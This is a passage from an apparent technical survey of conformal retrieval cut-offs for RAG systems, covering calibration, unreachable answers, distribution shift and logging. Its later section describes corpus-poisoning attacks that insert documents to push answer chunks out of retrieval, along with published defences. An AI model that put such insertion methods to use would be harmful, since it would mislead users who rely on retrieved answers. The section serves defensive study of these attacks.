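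The calibration queries, many of them written by DeepSeek-V3.2, are also unlike the agent's. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to identify a television serial based on Sarah Waters' first novel. It guesses the title and searches for "Jim McManus Tipping the Velvet", combining its guess with an actor's name from the question. A query that already contains the answer will have different similarity scores from one that doesn't. The agent's query style also changes throughout training, and each later query depends on what earlier searches returned.

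Zhu and colleagues recognise that a changing agent breaks exchangeability, and they keep updating the threshold they use during training to judge the agent's confidence in its answers, but they leave the retrieval cut-off fixed. A sounder approach would be to finish training, collect the queries the final agent writes, label the documents and calibrate again. The new cut-off changes what the agent reads, and so what it searches for next, so the developer should then check coverage with that cut-off in place.

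### When the set exceeds the context budget

Even with a good score, some sets will be too long for the prompt, too expensive to process or, as Rouzrokh and colleagues warn, long enough to make the model's answers worse. An average of 30 chunks could mean 10 for most questions and 200 for a few, so a developer should check the largest sets as well as the average before launch.

Dropping the chunks that don't fit in the prompt breaks the guarantee unless the developer recalibrates. The developer can include the limit in the calibration by giving the worst possible score to any answer chunk ranked below it. Suppose the prompt has room for 20 chunks, and the answer is among the top 20 for 168 of the hospital's 200 calibration questions. No cut-off can reach a 90% target, which needs 181 questions, but an 80% target needs only 161 and is achievable. With the 80% target, many questions will get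 fewer than 20 chunks.

A system that always fills the prompt with 20 chunks needs no cut-off. Its coverage is a simple proportion, 84% (95% confidence interval 78% to 88%), and the developer can decide whether that is good enough.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, offer a formal way to start from the size. Their examples include a doctor who has time to consider only a few diagnoses. The method takes a limit on the set, which may vary from case to case, and works out the error rate that goes with it. It needs positive scores that are higher for worse matches. For a single question, the error rate is roughly

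α̃ = average score of the calibration answers / score of the best chunk left out.

Coverage is then at least approximately 1 minus the average of α̃. The developer estimates that average by treating each calibration question in turn as the new one.

This method works badly with cosine similarity. If the score is 1 minus the similarity and answer chunks average 0.30, then a best excluded chunk with a score of 0.45 gives an α̃ of 67%, which guarantees only 33% coverage. Even if every excluded chunk had a similarity of 0, and so a score of 1, the guarantee would be only 70%. The method needs a score that rises steeply for bad matches, such as the negative logarithm of a reranker's probability. If answer chunks average 0.1 on that scale and the best excluded chunk has a probability of 1%, α̃ is about 2%. For a fixed number of chunks, the simple proportion is easier and usually more informative.

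If the target and the limit conflict, the developer can improve the score, accept a higher error rate or ask the user for more detail. *Show, Don't Ask* does the last, treating a large set as a sign that the query is ambiguous. The system answers if the set is small and otherwise asks for clarification, up to a maximum number of turns. For "grapefruit ok?", it could ask which medicine the patient takes. The calibration set would then need to include clarified questions as well, because their similarity scores are likely to be higher.

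The developer should choose between scores by comparing the sizes of their retrieved sets at equal measured coverage, using tuning questions kept separate from the calibration set.

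## When the answer is missing from the candidate list

In practice, the cut-off applies only to the K chunks on the candidate list. If K is 10 and the answer chunk ranks fourteenth, no cut-off can include it, and lowering the cut-off only admits more of the ten listed chunks. Many search engines also use approximate search, which is faster than comparing the question with every chunk but occasionally misses a good match. A 90% guarantee can therefore hold for questions whose answer chunk is on the list but fail across all the questions users ask.

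### How missed answers lower coverage

Call a question reachable if its answer chunk is on the candidate list, and let ρ be the share of questions that are reachable. It is easy to calibrate on reachable questions alone. A labeller who reads only the top K finds no answer chunk for the others, has no similarity to record and leaves them out. The resulting cut-off keeps the answer chunk for at least 1 − α of reachable questions and for none of the rest, so

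overall coverage = P(reachable) × P(kept, given reachable) ≥ ρ(1 − α).

With ρ at 85% and α at 10%, the guarantee is 76.5%. Users could miss the answer to 23.5% of their questions, more than twice the 10% the developer intended.

The conformal proof is still correct in this case because, as long as the search engine and K stay the same, the reachable calibration questions are exchangeable with new reachable questions. But the guarantee applies only to reachable questions, so it covers fewer questions than "90%" suggests. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) describes the same limit for sets of generated answers, where coverage can't exceed the share of questions for which the model produced the right answer at least once, whatever the error rate.

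Published results often leave this loss out. In *TRAQ*, Li and colleagues tested only on questions that met their assumptions, including that the relevant passage is in the top 20. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, their retriever placed the relevant passage in the top 20 for 75.7% of test questions, so a 90% retrieval guarantee on those questions would cover about 68% of all test questions.

### Giving each miss an infinite score

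The sound method is to keep these questions in the calibration set and give each an infinite score, the worst possible, as with answer chunks that don't fit in the prompt. Suppose the search misses the answer chunk for 30 of the hospital's 200 calibration questions. A 90% target requires 181 finite scores and only 170 exist, so the cut-off is infinite and the developer can see that the target is unreachable.

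At an 80% target, k is 161, so the cut-off keeps the answer chunk for 161 of the 170 reachable questions, or 94.7%. Without the small-sample correction, the figure would be 80/85, or 94.1%. The system has to cover nearly all the reachable questions to make up for the unreachable ones, so it has to retrieve more text for every question.

With u misses among n questions, the lowest error rate that gives a finite cut-off is (u + 1)/(n + 1). For the hospital this is 31/201, or 15.4%. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) describes a similar minimum for sets of sampled answers, where some calibration questions have no acceptable answer among the samples.

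An infinite cut-off should stop the launch. If the system ran with it anyway, it would pass on the whole candidate list and cover about 85% of questions. The usual proof would not reveal the shortfall, because it counts an infinite score as within an infinite cut-off. In their work on partial verification, Yu and colleagues state that the probability of getting a finite cut-off and then missing the answer is still at most α. This is weaker than guaranteeing 90% coverage whenever the cut-off is finite. For example, if only 89% of questions are reachable, the calibration set can by chance still give a finite cut-off at a 90% target.

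When the target is close to the limit, the cut-off can be finite or infinite depending on which problems are used for calibration. Yu and colleagues also tested their method on mathematics problems, using a small Llama model to generate 256 answers to each. For 9.6% of the problems, none of the 256 was correct. With 300 calibration problems and a 90% target, the cut-off was infinite in 43% of random splits. It is finite only if at most 29 of the 300 problems lack a correct answer, and the expected number is 28.8, so small differences between splits decide the result. The sets held 198 answers on average at this target. At an 80% target, the cut-off was always finite and the average fell to 31.

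If the search can't reach the target rate, the developer can accept a lower rate or improve the search. The simplest improvement is to increase K. This doesn't necessarily lengthen the prompt, because the cut-off removes weak candidates afterwards.

Questions that the documents cannot answer usually don't belong in the calibration set. The labeller has to look beyond the top K results to distinguish them from questions whose answer is in the documents but which the search missed. Telling the two apart is easy when a question was generated from a known chunk, because the developer can check whether that chunk is on the candidate list.

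### Ten candidates on thirteen datasets

*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, by Geissler and colleagues, examines this problem on Google's Natural Questions dataset and the 12 RAGBench datasets. Keyword search with BM25 returned ten chunks per question, and the error rate was 10%. The calibration scores came only from correct chunks among those ten, so the guarantee covered only questions for which BM25 had returned a correct chunk.

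The paper proposes two diagnostics:

- m₁ is the share of questions for which at least one chunk passes the cut-off.
- m₂ is the average share of the ten chunks that pass.

Neither measures coverage, because both count every chunk that passes, correct or not. But m₁ is an upper limit on at-least-one coverage, since a question with no passing chunks has no passing answer chunk. This coverage must therefore be low when m₁ is low, but it can also be low when m₁ is high, because wrong chunks raise m₁ just as much as correct ones.

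Geissler and colleagues also had Llama-3-8B answer the questions, once with all ten chunks and once with only those that passed. GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers were factually consistent. Seven of the thirteen datasets show the range of results:

| Dataset | m₁ | m₂ | Consistent answers, all ten chunks | Consistent answers, passing chunks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA | 61.4% | 61.4% | 65.3% | 49.7% |
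| FinQA | 75.8% | 72.6% | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| eManual | 82.7% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| Natural Questions | 91.1% | 74.9% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| ExpertQA | 93.7% | 66.9% | 53.0% | 59.5% |
| CUAD | 94.8% | 94.8% | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| HotpotQA | 97.9% | 27.0% | 74.5% | 78.8% |

At-least-one coverage was at most 61.4% on TAT-QA, a set of financial questions. Geissler and colleagues attribute the low values on TAT-QA and FinQA, another financial dataset, to BM25 failing to rank the correct chunk in the top ten. Filtering made answers worse on the three datasets where m₁ was well below 90%, but it helped or made little difference on most of the others.

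Chunks missing from the candidate list can't fully explain the worse answers, because the model didn't have those chunks without the filter either. The filter probably removed useful text as well. On TAT-QA, m₁ and m₂ are equal, so whenever any chunk passed, all ten did. For the other 39% of questions, the model got no text. One likely reason is that BM25 adds up a score for each matching word. Longer questions therefore tend to have higher scores, and a single cut-off can reject every chunk for a short question.

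The gains are less certain than the losses. On CUAD, too, either all ten chunks passed or none did, so filtering changed the prompt for only about 5% of questions. Changing so few prompts could hardly have raised the share of consistent answers by 5.5 points, so some of that gain must be noise. The standard errors are 1.9 points on CUAD and 0.7 on TAT-QA and FinQA, where the losses were 10 to 16 points. The language models are also old, and current ones might make better use of unfiltered text.

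### Why an empty set does not mean "no answer"

A system can reply that the documents contain no answer whenever no chunk passes the cut-off, but the guarantee only partly supports this rule. An empty set is a miss for a reachable question, so on average at most a share α of reachable questions get one. The guarantee does not limit how often an unanswerable question gets a set of irrelevant chunks, because the calibration set contained no such questions.

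Suppose the candidate list contains the answer to 900 of 1,000 questions, and the documents can't answer the other 100. With α at 10%, the 90% guarantee allows up to 90 of the 900 answerable questions to get an empty set. If 90 do, and 20 of the unanswerable questions do too, then reading an empty set as "no answer" is correct for 20 of 110 empty sets, or 18%.

Jenkins and Cardei ran a small live pilot in which this rule failed completely. They turned 60 VitaminC claims into questions, and BM25 fetched eight passages for each from a corpus of 15,000. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote answers and split them into 194 claims. The system then looked for evidence for each claim, using the cut-offs calibrated earlier on VitaminC at α = 10%. A stronger model, Claude Fable 5, labelled which passages supported or refuted each claim.

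For 176 of the 194 claims, the search returned no supporting passage, yet the system labelled 54.5% of these as supported. It should have abstained on the 142 claims with no evidence on either side, but it never did. It included a supporting passage for 17 of the 18 claims that had support. This fits the 90% target, although with so few claims the true rate could be from 74% to 99%.

The figure of 176 is not a fair estimate of how often BM25 fails, because 170 of the 194 claims were statements about missing context, which a Wikipedia passage would rarely support. The system's failure to abstain is more informative, and the low cut-off explains it. To reach 90% coverage on VitaminC, the system had to accept any passage with at least an 8.2% probability of supporting the claim. At least one of eight passages on roughly the right topic will usually meet that cut-off.

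The same rule worked much better on FEVER, where the calibrated cut-off required a probability of 59.5%. The system abstained on 73% of the claims that had no evidence, and 73% of its abstentions were correct. How well an empty set detects a missing answer therefore depends on the cut-off, which is calibrated only for coverage. Some scores, such as the calibrated count and the ratio to the top similarity, can't produce an empty set.

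### A coverage study with unanswerable questions set aside

*Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification* (Veselý, 2026), a research project at the Czech Technical University in Prague, examines both coverage and the detection of failed searches. The project was for an assistant at the Czech nuclear regulator. The collection has 517 page images from five decrees. GPT-4o wrote 1,510 questions: 510 direct ones, 500 paraphrases and 500 that the decrees don't answer.

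The coverage study had to leave out the last 500, since they have no relevant page to calibrate on. Half of the other 1,010 questions served for calibration and half for testing, with a separate cut-off for direct questions and for paraphrases. Coverage is the average over 200 random splits:

| Target | Coverage, direct questions | Coverage, paraphrases | Mean pages returned | Median pages returned |
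|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 117 | 106 |
| 90% | 90.0% | 90.2% | 47 | 27 |
| 80% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 20 | 8 |

Coverage matches the targets almost exactly, as it should when random splits make the two halves exchangeable, so the set sizes are more informative. At a 95% target, the average set holds more than a fifth of the collection, which Veselý calls unworkable for a system that passes along ten pages or fewer.

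The study could reach 90% and 95% because it applied the cut-off to all 517 pages. It could not have done so with a candidate list of ten. In the detection study's test data, the relevant page was in the top ten for 174 of 202 answerable questions, or 86%, so a 90% target is impossible with that list. Calibrating to 90% on only the questions whose relevant page is in the top ten would give about 78% across all answerable questions.

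### A separate test for missing answers

To detect failed searches, Veselý trained a classifier on 24 features. Most describe how similarity varies across the list, such as the difference in similarity between the first and tenth pages. Five describe the question's wording, such as its length and whether it contains digits. Veselý compared this classifier with the top similarity alone, with a language model that reads the retrieved pages, and with a combination of the classifier and the language model.

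The second column in the table shows how well each method separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The third shows the share of unanswerable questions accepted when the threshold accepts 90% of direct questions.

| Method | Separation | Unanswerable questions let through | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top similarity | 0.489 | Not given | 7 microseconds |
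| Classifier | 0.949 | 12% | 2 milliseconds |
| Language model reading the pages | 0.886 | 28% | 6.3 seconds |
| Classifier and language model | 0.970 | 6% | 6.3 seconds |

The first row matters most for conformal retrieval, because a similarity cut-off gives an empty set exactly when the top similarity is below it. On this collection, the top similarity did no better than guessing at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so an empty set can't separate them either, wherever the cut-off lies.

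The classifier does better because it looks at the whole list. For an answerable question, one page often stands out from the rest, while for an unanswerable question, the pages tend to be all moderately similar to the question. The language model made more mistakes because the retrieved pages were on related topics. For example, a question about reactor safety might bring up pages on radiation protection, which look relevant but don't contain the answer.

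These results are probably optimistic. GPT-4o wrote the answerable and unanswerable questions under different instructions, and some of the unanswerable ones cite decrees that aren't in the collection. A classifier with access to length, digits and punctuation may partly have learned to recognise how GPT-4o writes unanswerable questions. The 12% also comes from only 100 test questions, so the true rate could be between 7% and 20%.

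The classifier doesn't transfer well to new collections either. Veselý also tested it on ViDoRe V3, a benchmark of page images from eight fields, where it had to predict whether the top ten results included a page that was sufficient to answer the question. Separation was 0.856 when the training data came from the same field and 0.706 when it came only from other fields. A developer should therefore expect to label some successful and failed searches from the system's own collection.

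An answerability test like this has no guarantee of its own, but a developer can calibrate it by applying the conformal rule to a set of unanswerable questions. This gives a threshold that catches, say, 90% of such questions. Li and colleagues do this for questions that the language model cannot answer. The guarantee covers only unanswerable questions like those in the set, and a representative set is hard to collect because users can ask about anything. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many answerable questions the system refuses.

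Azizi shows how such a test affects coverage. The developer trains a classifier to predict which questions are reachable and calibrates only on the questions the classifier accepts. If a share φ of the accepted questions is unreachable, coverage among accepted questions is guaranteed to be between 1 − α − φ and 1 − φ. With α at 10% and φ at 5%, that range is 85% to 95%. In Azizi's experiments on generated answers, the test still accepted many unreachable questions, and average coverage was 74% on accepted questions, compared with 65% on all questions.

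### What to log

The Czech regulator must be able to audit every answer. Veselý's design therefore logs the retrieved pages, their similarities and the decision based on them, so that someone can reproduce the decision weeks later. For conformal retrieval, each record should contain:

- the question, K, the cut-off, and the versions of the embedding model and the index
- the identifier and score of every candidate, including those below the cut-off
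- the number of candidates that passed
- the result of any answerability test, and whether the system answered or refused.

The number of candidates that pass the cut-off is useful even without labels. The share of questions with at least one passing candidate is m₁. If m₁ is below the target, coverage is too low or many questions are unanswerable. When all K candidates pass, the next chunk might have passed too, so if this happens for many questions, that is a reason to try a larger K.

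Only labels can show how often the search misses the answer. A person can take 100 random questions from the log, look for the answer by other means, such as a keyword search or a much longer candidate list, and record why each miss occurred:

| Cause of the miss | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The documents do not contain the answer | Add documents, or improve the answerability test |
| The answer chunk is not on the candidate list | Increase K, or improve the search |
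| The answer chunk is on the list but below the cut-off | Check whether such misses exceed the error rate, and recalibrate if they do |

Veselý lists common reasons for the second kind of miss. The question may differ from the document in wording or language, or use specialised terms that the embedding model handles badly. The answer may also be spread over chunks that a single search does not find together.

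The same sample gives an estimate of ρ. If the answer chunk is on the candidate list for 85 of 100 answerable questions, the 95% confidence interval for ρ is 77% to 91%. A developer who wants to promise 90% therefore needs a larger sample or a better search.

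## When questions or documents change after calibration

A cut-off keeps its guarantee only while new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. Over months of use, people start asking about other topics, staff add and delete documents, engineers replace the embedding model, and an attacker may plant documents. These changes affect the scores of answer chunks differently:

| Change | Effect on the scores of answer chunks | What the developer needs |
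|---|---|---|
| New kinds of question | They follow a different distribution, so coverage can rise or fall | New questions, usually with labels |
| Updated collection | Old chunks keep their cosine similarities, but answers can disappear or multiply | A check of the old labels |
| New embedding model or chunking | Every score changes | The old labelled questions, scored again |
| Documents inserted by an attacker | Cosine similarities stay the same, but ranks and normalised scores change | Defences for the collection and the prompt |

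### New documents and new software

If the system applies a fixed cosine cut-off to the whole collection, adding documents can't reduce at-least-one coverage of the old questions, because a new answer chunk can only raise the highest similarity among answer chunks. It can reduce all-evidence coverage, because a new relevant chunk may score below the cut-off. Deleting or rewriting an answer chunk can reduce at-least-one coverage. Keyword scores such as BM25 are less stable because they depend on how common each word is in the whole collection.

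A new embedding model makes the old cut-off meaningless. The labelled chunks still answer their questions, so the hospital only has to embed them and its 200 questions with the new model, then take the 20th lowest similarity as the new cut-off. Another chunk that contains the answer may now score higher than the labelled one, which can make the cut-off lower than necessary but not too high.

When the developer changes how documents are split into chunks, the existing labels no longer match the chunks. If each label was stored as a position in a document, a program can find the new chunk at that position. A person then needs to check only the answers that a new chunk boundary has split.

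### Moving a cut-off to other questions

New kinds of question are harder to deal with, because the old labels may say little about them. Jenkins and Cardei tested this by moving cut-offs between their two fact-checking benchmarks, with a 90% target for supporting evidence:

| Calibration data | Test data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | VitaminC | 91.9% |
| VitaminC | FEVER | 93.5% |
| FEVER | FEVER | 83.3% |
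| FEVER | VitaminC | 77.9% |

VitaminC's cut-off was much looser than FEVER's (8.2% against 59.5%), so it let through more passages and covered enough claims on FEVER. FEVER's stricter cut-off missed too much on VitaminC. The 93.5% coverage on FEVER was therefore luck and doesn't show that VitaminC is a good calibration set for FEVER.

The 83.3% coverage within FEVER is harder to explain. If the calibration set held about as many supported claims as the test set, which had 479, the standard deviation of coverage is about 1.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Jenkins and Cardei had taken the claims in file order. When they shuffled the claims, coverage rose to an average of 88.6% over five draws, and they attribute the gap to differences between Wikipedia pages.

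Coverage was worse for refuting evidence. At an 80% target it was 67.3%, and this 12.7-point shortfall was the largest in the study. At a 90% target, shuffling raised coverage only from 81.5% to 83.6%. A random split of one pool would make the two halves exchangeable, so something else must explain the remaining gap. The calibration and test claims may come from separate parts of the dataset, as they do for VitaminC.

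Other conformal methods show the same asymmetry. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) calibrates how much of a model's reasoning to accept. With a 5% error target, a rule calibrated on arithmetic had a 14.8% error rate on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, while a rule calibrated on GSM8K had a 5.1% error rate on arithmetic. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also found that a filter for generated claims could fall below its target when the calibration claims came from another source.

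A safety margin can absorb some of the shift. *CARE* (2026), which controls omissions from medical summaries, applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 20 combinations. The violation rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of them and reached 15.5% in the other. On the original data, the rates had been well below the limit, so they could rise without exceeding it. The thresholds were inefficient on the new data, however, and *CARE* still recommends recalibrating for a new domain.

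### How an average hides a failing topic

Suppose vaccination accounts for 5% of the hospital's questions, and coverage on that topic drops from 90% to 50% because patients start using a new brand name. Overall coverage falls only from 90% to 88%. An estimate of coverage from 200 random questions has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so it would probably not reveal the problem.

Ten questions on vaccination alone would be more useful. The chance of finding the answer chunk for six or fewer of them is 83% if coverage on that topic is 50%, but about 1% if coverage is still 90%. A developer checking coverage should therefore take a few questions from every topic.

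Small samples can also make a topic's coverage look too low when it is adequate. When Jenkins and Cardei divided the VitaminC claims into 13 groups of pages, support coverage ranged from 83.0% to 96.3%, a spread they consider largely consistent with sampling noise.

Looking for unusual questions doesn't require labels. *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1* (2026), on legal case retrieval, measured each query's average cosine similarity to its five nearest training queries. If new queries resemble the old ones, about 5% of them should fall below the training queries' 5th percentile. The shares were 2.75% with one embedding model and 6.25% with another, so the test queries were not unusual, yet the system had done worse on the test than in cross-validation. This kind of check can't detect a deleted answer or a change in what counts as a good answer.

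### Recalibrating on new questions

The most dependable fix is to label some new questions and recalculate the cut-off. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) describes a method for deciding when a model should answer or abstain. Moving a threshold from an easy dataset to a hard one could raise the error rate to several times its target. Recalibrating on 25 labelled prompts from the new dataset brought the error rate back under control in every case, although the model then answered fewer questions.

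With 25 labelled questions and a 90% target, the cut-off is the second-lowest similarity. Coverage then averages 92%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between calibration sets. That is enough for an urgent recalibration, and more labels can be added later.

### A separate cut-off for each group

A developer who knows which groups of questions behave differently can set a separate cut-off for each. The usual rule, k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, applies within each group, where n is the number of calibration questions in that group. Coverage is then at least 1 − α in every group, so the guarantee still holds if the mix of groups changes, but not if there is a change within a group. The system also has to identify a question's group before it searches. At a 90% target, coverage in a group with 30 calibration questions still has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Twenty topics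 with 150 questions each would need 3,000 labels.

Jenkins and Cardei grouped FEVER claims by the first letter of the main Wikipedia page's name and set a separate cut-off for each group, except that groups with fewer than 30 calibration claims kept the overall cut-off.

| Target | One cut-off | A cut-off per group |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| 90% | 83.3% | 86.9% |
| 80% | 74.7% | 78.5% |

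Support coverage improved at every target level but remained below the target. The repair is reported as exploratory because it was chosen after the shortfall was seen, and it did not address refuting evidence. Part of the gain at the 95% target may come from rounding. With 30 to 38 claims in a group, the rule uses the lowest score as the cut-off, which gives average coverage of about 97% even if the groups are meaningless. A live system also may not know the right page until it has found the evidence.

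### Weighting the calibration questions

When the mix of questions changes but each kind stays the same, the developer can reuse the old labels by giving more weight to kinds that have become more common. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, cite Tibshirani and colleagues' 2019 paper on this method. The weight of a question q is

w(q) = share of its kind among new questions / share of its kind among calibration questions.

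For a new question q, the cut-off is the highest calibration similarity t for which

(total weight of calibration questions with similarity ≥ t) / (total weight of all calibration questions + w(q)) ≥ 1 − α.

With equal weights, the weighted rule is the same as the ordinary one. In the earlier hospital example, a fifth of the 200 questions were hard, and the cut-off missed about 15 of those 40 and 5 of the 160 easy ones. If half of new questions are hard, each hard calibration question gets a weight of 2.5 and each easy one 0.625. The weighted rule then lets the cut-off miss at most seven of the hard ones, which restores 90% coverage for the new mix. The cut-off is noisier, though, because the 200 weighted questions carry about as much information as 128 unweighted ones.

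The method needs no labels for the new questions, only a way to estimate the weights, such as counting topics or training a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. But it assumes covariate shift, which *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) defines as a change in the inputs but not in the relation between inputs and labels. It also can't help with questions that have no counterpart in the calibration set, because there are no similar examples to give more weight to.

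*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses sentence embeddings to measure how similar a new question is to each calibration question, so it doesn't need named groups. Its language experiments test generated answers to a mix of trivia questions and mathematics problems. The idea should also work for retrieval, where the embeddings already exist, but that would need to be tested separately.

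### Adjusting the error rate from observed misses

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the cut-off after every question. The system uses a working error rate αₜ in place of α and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the retrieved set lacked the answer chunk and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.05. The two balance when one question in ten is a miss.

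The guarantee needs no exchangeability. Adding up the updates over T questions gives

share of misses − α = (α₁ − αₜ at the end) / (γT).

The working rate can't fall much below zero, because at zero the system returns everything and misses nothing. If the rate starts at 10%, the share of misses is therefore at most about 12.1% after 1,000 questions, whatever order they arrive in. After 200 questions the limit is looser, at about 20.5%. A larger step reacts faster but makes the cut-off jump around. Zhu and colleagues smooth the updates in their agent training with a weighted average of past misses.

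The argument fails when the search returns a short candidate list. If the list lacks the answer chunk for 15% of questions, even returning the whole list misses the answer more than 10% of the time, and the working rate keeps falling without reducing the misses.

Recalibrating from user feedback can also set the cut-off too high. Users can point to the answer chunk only if the system retrieved it, so the similarities recorded from their feedback all lie above the current cut-off. Recalculating from these alone raises the cut-off, which causes more misses that nobody records.

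Ge and colleagues tested adaptive conformal inference on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, with one answer chunk and 50 irrelevant chunks per question. It failed to keep its 90% coverage over 10,000 questions. A simpler method raises the cut-off itself after a success and lowers it after a miss, so it needs to know only whether the search succeeded. This method kept its coverage but adapted slowly.

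One method starts by returning everything and only ever raises the cut-off. When the user reports a miss, it records the current cut-off in place of the missed text's unknown similarity. It leaves a safety margin of √(ln T / t) after t of T questions. With T at 10,000, this margin is larger than 10 points for the first 921 questions, so the system excludes nothing until then. By the end, the margin has shrunk to 3 points. The method suits a new system without a calibration set, but it assumes that all the questions come from one unchanging source. If they become harder, the cut-off can't come down again.

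*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) removes that assumption. Its algorithm chooses cut-offs at random from a grid, with probabilities that depend on past results. A miss at one cut-off implies a miss at every stricter one, so each result gives information about several cut-offs. In the long run, the share of misses is at most α, even if the stream of questions changes in response to the algorithm. The experiments cover classification and regression, not retrieval.

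All of these guarantees for changing streams hold only on average over time. With a 90% target, a system would satisfy them by returning every passage for nine questions in ten and none for the tenth, so a developer still has to check coverage within each topic and the number of passages returned.

| Repair | Labels after launch | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the old questions again | None, if the answer chunks still exist | The questions themselves have not changed |
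| A cut-off per group | None | Enough calibration questions in each group |
| Weighting | None, only unlabelled questions | Each kind of question behaves as before |
| New calibration set | 25 for a rough repair, 150 or more for a stable one | The new sample represents current use |
| Online adjustment | A success or miss for each question used in an update | Hundreds or thousands of reliable reports |

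### When an attacker inserts documents

An inserted document affects conformal retrieval differently depending on the score. The following is reasoning from the formulas, not an experimental result. Suppose the answer chunk has a similarity of 0.80 and ranks first, and then someone adds a document with a similarity of 0.95:

| Score | Answer chunk before | Answer chunk after |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
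| Rank, for a calibrated count | 1 | 2 |
| Ratio to the top similarity | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Ratio with rank discount, λ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Under a fixed cosine cut-off over the whole collection, the answer chunk still passes and coverage holds. But the misleading document also passes, as would a hundred others like it. The language model then receives the right answer among many wrong ones, which the coverage figure does not reflect. If the prompt has room for only 20 chunks, the inserted documents can also displace the answer chunk.

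The rank-discounted score falls to 53% of its former value (0.80/0.95 × 1/log₂3). The cut-off in the earlier two-question example was 0.59, so the answer chunk would now be left out. The scores that keep retrieved sets small do so by comparing chunks with each other, which makes them more sensitive to change.

If calibration sets the cut-off at r chunks, and at most m inserted chunks can reach the top of the list for any question, then returning r + m chunks preserves the guarantee, because the answer's rank worsens by at most m. This does not preserve the quality of the prompt.

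Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how often a fixed top ten still contained a relevant document after such insertions:

| Collection and search method | Clean collection | Five inserted documents for the tested question | Five for every question at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, BM25 | 80.0% | 74.0% | 55.0% |
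| SciFact, keywords and vectors | 66.3% | 54.7% | 41.0% |
| NFCorpus, BM25 | 67.8% | 61.9% | 54.8% |
| NFCorpus, keywords and vectors | 62.2% | 55.1% | 52.0% |

In the third column, the inserted documents made up only 0.10–0.14% of the collection. On SciFact they took about five of the ten places, so the answer was still retrieved only if it would otherwise have ranked in roughly the top five. In the last column, an extreme case, they made up 22–31% of the collection. These are stress tests with documents written for particular questions, and they don't estimate how often attacks happen.

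Filtering can itself lower ranking quality. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects documents repeating too many of the question's words. Even its loosest setting, which rejects only documents containing nearly all of those words, removed all of the targeted documents from the combined search. But on the clean NFCorpus collection, the same filter halved ranking quality, from an nDCG of 0.267 to 0.134. On SciFact it fell only slightly, from 0.465 to 0.440.

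### What published defences guarantee

Most defences with a proof protect the answer or keep bad passages out of the context, rather than protecting coverage. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, divide the retrieved passages into groups, have the language model respond to each group alone and combine the responses. One bad passage can then affect only one response. On RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about current events, the system answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack. It could certify that its answers to 38% of questions would be correct whatever a limited number of inserted passages contained. The proof doesn't apply when bad passages outnumber useful ones.

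*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other, and prefers higher-ranked documents in a tie. If an attacker controls at most a fifth of the retrieved documents and the contradiction detector makes few enough errors, the chance that a malicious document remains shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved documents grows. This result applies when many documents are retrieved, but most systems retrieve 20 or fewer. With a perfect detector, the method keeps exactly the honest documents as long as they are in the majority.

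*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares how each document changes the internal state of a separate language model and removes the outliers. It provably removes every poisoned document if these are a minority and clearly separated from the clean ones. The method keeps at most half of the retrieved documents, rounded up, so it can also discard the answer chunk. *PRA-RAG* (2026) certifies an upper limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the combined meaning of the retrieved text.

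Relying on the majority is risky when genuine documents disagree. If the hospital has one new guideline and four old leaflets with the previous dose, a majority-based filter could remove the guideline. *GuardRAG* (2026), which filters clusters of similar documents, acknowledges the related risk of removing genuine documents that closely agree, and that a few poisoned documents may form too weak a pattern to detect.

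Filters that act earlier have weaker guarantees. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, divide documents into fragments and retrieve the documents that come up most often across combinations of fragments. The majority-vote proof behind this idea holds for a single returned document but not for a longer list, so the evidence for their method is experimental. *RAGuard* (2026) notes that its filter can act only on search results, and does not address attacks that keep relevant documents out of them. According to *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), RAG defences still show substantial weaknesses in recent benchmarks.

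A developer who adds a filter after the cut-off should also run it on the calibration questions and assign the lowest possible similarity to any answer chunk it removes, so that the removal counts as a miss. The coverage guarantee then accounts for the filter's mistakes on clean documents, but not for its mistakes during an attack.

### Corrupted questions and calibration data

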